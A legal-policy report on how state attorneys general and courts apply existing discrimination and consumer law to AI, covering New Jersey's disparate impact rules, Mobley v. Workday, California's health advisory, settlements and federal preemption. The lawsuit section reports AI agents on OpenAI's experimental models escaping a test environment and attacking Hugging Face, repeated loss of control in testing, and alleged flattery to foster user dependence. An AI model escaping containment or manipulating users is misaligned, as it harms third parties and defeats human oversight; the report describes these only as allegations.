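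Insurers had more success. They argued that the Division had no authority over their industry. The Division removed every reference to insurance from the rule but maintained that the scope of the LAD had not changed.

According to the official announcement, Insider NJ's *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules* (2025), the rule creates no additional liability. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025) likewise says that it "largely codifies existing law". But parts of the rule are more specific than anything in the Law Against Discrimination (LAD). For example, a hiring tool that screens people by their schedules must include a way to request an accommodation. People can also challenge a practice once a company has approved or announced it, even if the company hasn't started using it.

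The Division published answers to frequently asked questions in March 2026. In *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules*, the consultant Grace Boudjalis reported that the answers identify inadequately tested automated tools as a possible source of disparate impact. She also warned employers that a hiring test that satisfies federal law may still violate the LAD, because an alternative can now qualify even if it is somewhat less valid, more expensive or less efficient.

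### Why buying the tool is no defense

New Jersey's office wrote that employers and landlords remain liable for a vendor's tool even if they don't understand how it works. This follows because the state's Law Against Discrimination (LAD) makes an employer responsible for its own hiring practices, which include using a vendor's scores.

The proposed rule included an example in which an employer could avoid liability by taking "reasonable steps" to check a vendor's algorithm beforehand. The Division deleted the example, explaining that an employer must take such steps but may still be liable if the tool discriminates. It promised more guidance on what counts as reasonable. The 2025 guidance had already suggested independent bias audits before and after deployment, and checks on data quality.

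In California, a rejected applicant may also be able to sue the vendor under the state Supreme Court's decision in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), a case that involved no AI. Employers had made job offers conditional on a medical screening by U.S. Healthworks, whose questionnaire asked about topics such as menstrual problems and HIV. Kristina Raines refused to give the date of her last period and lost her offer. The court held that an employer's business agent can be directly liable under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, California's employment and housing discrimination statute, if the agent has at least five employees and carries out regulated activities on the employer's behalf. A vendor whose software rejects applicants for an employer plausibly fits that description, but one that only supplies a spreadsheet does not.

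*Mobley v. Workday* is testing the same idea against an AI vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used Workday's hiring software. Judge Rita Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. Nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But she let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, since they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing applicants.

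In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age claim. In 2026 she held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute, as HR Dive reported. That July she refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She had also allowed claims under California's statute, even from applicants who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designed and controlled its tools there, according to MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026).

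More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and reject other proposed classes that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data Workday had to hand over does not include it. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

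No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated. The dispute over data also shows that the first step of the disparate impact test can be hard for applicants, because they need selection rates by group and the company may never have recorded the groups.

### Oregon's Equality Act

The Oregon Department of Justice discussed civil rights law only briefly in its 2024 guidance. It wrote that the state's Equality Act, which bans discrimination based on characteristics such as race, sex and disability, also applies when a company uses AI. As an example, it described a mortgage system that repeatedly rejects qualified applicants from certain neighborhoods or ethnic backgrounds because its developer trained it on historically biased data.

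The department did not set out a test for disparate impact or explain what defense a lender would have. Oregon law is clearer about rentals, where a separate statute lets a court find discrimination if a landlord's neutral screening rule harms a protected group more than others. That statute fits tenant-screening software well, but not the department's mortgage example.

### California's health care advisory

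Bonta's office began its health care advisory with the rule that only people can hold a medical license, so a clinic or insurer cannot delegate the practice of medicine to AI. A doctor may consult software, but a company that lets software override her decisions may be practicing medicine unlawfully. The principle is settled, but its limits are less clear because the licensing statutes don't specify how carefully a doctor must review a recommendation before accepting it.

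The legislature set more precise rules for health insurers. Under SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not an AI tool, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must first consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers can still use AI to review requests, but the tool may not base its decision solely on data about groups of patients. The statute does not cover self-funded employer plans, which federal law largely exempts from state insurance regulation.

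For discrimination, Bonta's office relied partly on Government Code section 11135, which applies to programs that the state runs or funds. State regulations under it ban practices with a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. The section covers a hospital that accepts Medi-Cal, the state's health program for people with low incomes, but may not cover a private clinic that takes no state money. The Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to businesses generally, but California's Supreme Court has held that it requires intentional discrimination unless the conduct also violates federal disability law. Disparate impact law therefore does not fully cover some private providers.

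Bonta's office also discussed California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which generally requires a provider to get a patient's authorization before using medical information for purposes unnecessary to the patient's care. A hospital that wants to train a commercial model on old records would struggle to show that the training is necessary to treat those patients. The office urged providers to tell patients whether they use patient information to train AI and how they use AI in decisions about care.

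The advisory gives five examples of uses that may be unlawful:

- denying insurance claims with AI in a way that overrides doctors' views about necessary treatment;
- drafting patient notes, messages or medical orders with AI that contain false or misleading information, including stereotypes about race;
- deciding who gets care from past claims data, so that patients who previously lacked access lose out again;
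- double-booking a patient's appointment because software predicts that this type of person is likely to miss it;
- weighing the costs and benefits of treatment with a system that undervalues the lives of disabled people.

The example about claims data closely matches the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Section 11135 would probably apply if a state-funded hospital used such a tool, and the researchers' revised version would be good evidence that a less discriminatory alternative existed. The double-booking example is harder to judge. A clinic that predicts missed appointments from a patient's own record has a better defense than one that predicts them from the patient's neighborhood or disability.

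Reed Smith's *California AG Explains How Laws May Apply to AI in Healthcare* called the office's view of existing law "expansive". That description fits the last two examples better than the first, which SB 1120 largely covers.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as possible. The order covers the EEOC and the Justice Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC had earlier filed a brief supporting Mobley.

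In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers organizations that receive federal money. The repeal did not affect Title VII, which covers employment. Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII in 1991, so only Congress can remove it. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue.

New Jersey's guidance cited several federal documents that agencies have since withdrawn. The EEOC removed its papers on AI in hiring and on disability from its website in January 2025, the month New Jersey published the guidance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circular on complex credit algorithms that May. Those were the three federal documents the guidance cited to support its statement that a company cannot blame a vendor or plead ignorance of how a tool works. The White House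 also replaced a 2024 memorandum that the guidance cited on reducing bias.

The withdrawals remove some of New Jersey's persuasive support but do not change the LAD, and the state's own rule now covers vendors' tools. New Jersey is still tied to federal practice in one way, because the Division promised to apply the Uniform Guidelines to the same extent as the EEOC does. That standard is awkward if the EEOC largely stops bringing disparate impact cases.

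The attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states responded in September 2026 with *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. California and Oregon joined, but New Jersey did not. The attorneys general called disparate impact liability a "longstanding, constitutional tool" and wrote that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite civil rights statutes.

Their argument is sound for Title VII but weaker for Title VI. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the US Supreme Court treated Title VI itself as banning only intentional discrimination. The ban on disparate impact came from agencies' regulations, which agencies can repeal if they follow the proper procedure. For state-funded hospitals in California, section 11135 still bans disparate impact.

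## Whether existing law is enough, too little or being stretched

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that consumer protection and civil rights statutes cover some uses of AI. Business groups and some governors conclude from this that states don't need separate AI statutes. Unions and civil liberties groups reply that existing law acts too late and depends on evidence that victims can't get. Some company lawyers and federal officials think the attorneys general are already demanding more than existing statutes require.

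### The case that existing law is enough

In early 2025, Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, which would have made companies responsible for protecting people from bias in AI decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and parole (StateScoop, *Virginia Governor Youngkin vetoes AI discrimination bill*). Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March 2025 (Ogletree Deakins). In his veto message, *Governor's Veto* (2025), he cited "many laws currently in place" on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel, and said the bill would most burden small firms without large compliance departments.

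The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had urged the veto, arguing that lawmakers should rely on existing law first and add new rules only where that law fails to address a harm. It complained that Virginia's legislature had never checked whether state law already covered the harms in the bill. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made nearly the same case in its *Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin in Opposition to VA HB 2094*. In *Opposition to Virginia HB2094 (2025)*, ALEC Action (2025) asked the state to use its existing statutes against "proven and specific harms".

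Relying on existing law has advantages. A general statute penalizes a harm whatever caused it, so it doesn't go out of date when the technology changes. It also creates no extra paperwork for companies that harm nobody. A statute written specifically for AI has to define AI, and the definition may not cover a company that does the same damage with a simple formula. After the veto, the National Law Review warned Virginia companies that they could still face liability for an AI tool's biased hiring decisions.

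The attorneys general have since done much of the analysis for their own states that the Chamber wanted from Virginia. But Bonta did not conclude that existing law was enough. In September 2025 he backed AB 1064, a bill to keep companion chatbots away from children if the bots were foreseeably capable of conduct such as encouraging self-harm, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

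Youngkin's message lists areas of law but no statutes, so it doesn't show that people affected by each kind of decision covered by HB 2094 already had a remedy. The veto also pleased some people who wanted more regulation. EPIC, a privacy group, had opposed the bill because of its loopholes and exemptions, according to its *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation*.

### The case that existing law leaves gaps

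New Jersey's legislature is considering four bills that would add to the duties its attorney general described. An Assembly committee advanced three of them, on insurance claims, tenant screening and mortgage lending, on 16 November 2026, according to Brodner (2026), in *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*. The committee heard testimony on the broadest bill, A4981, but did not vote on it. A4981 covers workplace monitoring, employment decisions and public benefits, and union representatives supported it.

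A4981 would address three weaknesses in a system that depends on lawsuits. First, people can't challenge software they don't know about, so employers would have to give workers and unions advance written notice. Second, people who do know about it still have to prove what it did, which is difficult when the company never recorded results by race or age, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* have found. The bill would require meaningful human oversight and let workers contest an adverse decision through a review process. Third, New Jersey's guidance recommends audits, but the Law Against Discrimination doesn't require a tool to pass a test before an employer starts using it. Under the bill, employers would need an independent assessment before using a covered system.

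The American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey had already raised the problem of proof when it objected to the "equally effective" standard in the state's disparate impact rule. Attorney General Ellen Rosenblum also expected further AI legislation when she issued Oregon's guidance. Business representatives testified against A4981. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar California bill, SB 7, in October 2025, partly because the state's privacy agency had just adopted its own rules on automated decisions.

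California's inquiry into hospital algorithms is good evidence that these gaps are real. On 31 August 2022, Bonta wrote to 30 hospital chief executives to ask which commercial decision tools they used and how they dealt with racial disparities in them, according to the California Hospital Association. KFF Health News' *After Election Win, California's AG Turns to Investigating Hospital Algorithms* reported that he believed the inquiry was the first of its kind. More than four years later, his office does not appear to have announced any findings, settlement or lawsuit from it.

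That silence doesn't show whether the hospitals discriminated. Even an office with 4,500 employees had to start by asking hospitals what software they were running, and a patient would have a much harder time finding out. In March 2026 Bonta opposed a federal proposal to stop requiring "model cards", which show hospitals how developers built and tested an AI product. He argued that health care providers would find it much harder to comply with the laws in his advisory without the cards. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration's Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency* (2026) cites the 2019 study of a biased hospital algorithm as evidence, but nothing from his inquiry.

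### The case that the offices are stretching the law

Law firms that advise companies have suggested, in mild terms, that the advisories stretch existing law. Reed Smith, for example, called Bonta's reading of health law "expansive". Their underlying concern is fair notice. Oregon's reading of the duty to disclose defects and Bonta's reading of supplier liability both go further than the law they cite. These readings increase a company's legal risk without a vote, a public comment period or, if the company settles, a court ruling.

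OpenAI has made a related complaint about Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If most of an industry tests its products in roughly the same way, a suit against one company can in effect set a new industry standard that no legislature wrote.

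In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump argued that Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The same objection would apply to New Jersey's disparate impact test.

Bonta's reply is that the lawsuit applies an old rule to a new product. When he announced it, he said companies may not build or test dangerous things without safeguards, "whether it's a car or a toy." As for whether companies had notice, the attorneys general can point out that they published their advisories almost two years before the largest suits. That answer works for false advertising, which the advisories discussed in detail, but it is weaker for the testing of experimental AI agents, which they did not discuss in detail.

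### Investigations and complaints

California's first prominent AI action after the advisories didn't get as far as a complaint, which would have recorded what the attorney general's office believed it could prove. In January 2026 Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation into sexual deepfakes that people had made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 16 January he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing them, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). The letter cited both the Unfair Competition Law and newer deepfake statutes. A month later the investigation was still open, and Bonta was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

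California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, is much more ambitious. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Bonta's office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The office also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

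In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring. That is a standard claim under the Unfair Competition Law if the state can show that the promises were false. The state also alleges that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that the whole community shares. In 2017 a California appellate court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. But those companies had marketed a product to the public, whereas OpenAI was experimenting with unreleased models.

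Eight other states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes Arizona's counts as a good guide to the rest. Arizona's counts vary in how far they go beyond an ordinary consumer case.

| Arizona's allegation against OpenAI | How well it fits consumer law |
|---|---|
| It made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store ratings | Well: false claims about a product are the ordinary case |
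| It hid its use of flattery and human-like behavior to make users dependent | Fairly well, if the omission misled customers about something important to them |
| It designed a dangerous, addictive product without adequate testing or age checks | Less well: a general ban on unfairness doesn't say how much testing is adequate |
| It offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice | Uncertain: OpenAI can argue that it supplies information and does not practice a profession |
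| It failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacks from consumers | Partly: hiding a risk is a familiar theory, but the state must connect it to what consumers bought |

Among the other states, Arkansas also alleges negligence, defective design and violations of its children's privacy statute, and Montana relies partly on its general privacy law. Iowa emphasizes harm to older residents, which can increase penalties. The states want civil penalties, deletion of data and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adds specified safeguards.

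*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers and that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to it for learning, information or practical skills. That figure doesn't rebut the allegations, which concern the users ChatGPT allegedly harmed and what OpenAI told everyone else.

Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, so Republicans as well as Democrats are using consumer law broadly. This use doesn't clearly conflict with federal policy, since the Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing on the day the states sued. A coalition of 42 states had already subpoenaed OpenAI in June, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026).

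Oregon's own main case is Rayfield's action against OpenAI. The $2.035 billion figure in that case equals the maximum penalty for 81,400 willful violations of the Unlawful Trade Practices Act. New Jersey does not appear to have brought a public case under the Law Against Discrimination over an automated tool. Its closest action is an April 2025 suit against RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, and several landlords. The state accused them of using the software to coordinate rents in violation of antitrust and consumer fraud laws.

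### Settlements

Texas reached an early settlement over generative AI with Pieces Technologies in September 2024, before any of the three states published guidance. The company sold hospitals a tool that summarized patients' conditions for medical staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and that advertising it violated the state's deceptive practices law. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure it advertises and to tell customers about the product's known risks.

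The Massachusetts settlement with the student lender Earnest, in July 2025, went further. Campbell's office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its automated lending models for disparate impact. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the office said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The office also said Earnest had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status and had given some people inaccurate reasons for denial. The company admitted no wrongdoing but paid $2.5 million and agreed to test its models and keep written policies on AI.

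Both settlements support the claim that existing law can change how companies use AI. The Earnest settlement also supports the view that existing law has gaps, because its detailed testing duties bind only Earnest, though other lenders could treat it as a warning.

In November 2025, California, Oregon and seven other states also settled with Greystar, the largest US landlord, over its use of RealPage's pricing software. Greystar agreed to pay $7 million and to stop using software that relies on competitors' confidential data to set rents.

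Enforcement is less effective when a company runs out of money. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service that faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its users' private chats became an asset for sale. Bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue a consumer protection suit against a bankrupt company, but not collect penalties outside the bankruptcy case.

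Bonta joined a coalition of 42 attorneys general in opposing Character.AI's asset sale. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered by minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). In early December, Character.AI announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said user data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The attorneys general may have helped win that exception, but they had also objected to the sale of adults' chats.

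### Court rulings

No court appears to have ruled on the merits of an attorney general's claim that a general consumer or civil rights statute covers an AI company's conduct. Private cases have produced only preliminary rulings. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including one under the state's unfair and deceptive practices law. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

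In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case, the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. American courts don't have to follow the decision, but it is a clear example of existing law being applied to a new product.

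### What legislatures did next

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses Air Canada's argument. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The legislature may have been clarifying the law more than changing it, since courts had shown little sign of accepting the defense. The statute leaves other defenses in place, including that the AI did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it, so plaintiffs still have to prove what the system did.

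AB 325 is better evidence of a gap, because it addresses how hard it is to prove an agreement between companies that use the same pricing software. Since January 2026, it has specifically banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. It also made such cases easier to plead. SB 763, a companion statute that Bonta sponsored, added civil penalties of up to $1 million per antitrust violation.

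Oregon's legislature passed a chatbot law, SB 1546, in 2026. From January 2027, operators of AI companions must tell users that they are not talking to a person, if users might otherwise be misled, and must have a plan for responding to suicidal users. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation. The disclosure duty partly confirms the view of Rosenblum's office, which had already argued that a bot posing as a human could break the trade practices act, but the duty to plan for suicidal users is new.

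An old statute is sometimes broader than its replacement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The law's loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack is not known to have caused either. Bonta's office named the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute on the cover of its complaint, but not SB 53.

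### Whether federal law will displace state law

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that July. The House text exempted generally applicable laws if a state applied them the same way to AI and to other systems with comparable functions. Under that wording, New Jersey could still have sued an employer over biased software, but many of California's AI-specific statutes would have been at risk.

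Supporters tried again that November through the annual defense bill. A coalition of 36 attorneys general, including Bonta and his counterparts in New Jersey and Oregon, told Congress that states must be able to use existing laws and develop new ones. Congress left the provision out. Trump's December order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered onerous. An executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself, so those challenges need a basis in the Constitution or a federal law.

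In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations that would preserve states' power to enforce general laws against AI companies, including laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. But it also asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when others use their models unlawfully. Under those terms, Arizona's false advertising count would probably survive, but an injunction halting OpenAI's tests might not. Bonta's theory that suppliers are liable for their customers' violations would be at serious risk.

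Congress has not enacted those recommendations. In early December 2026 it was considering three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Until Congress acts, states can keep enforcing their general statutes against AI companies, within federal limits such as Section 230.
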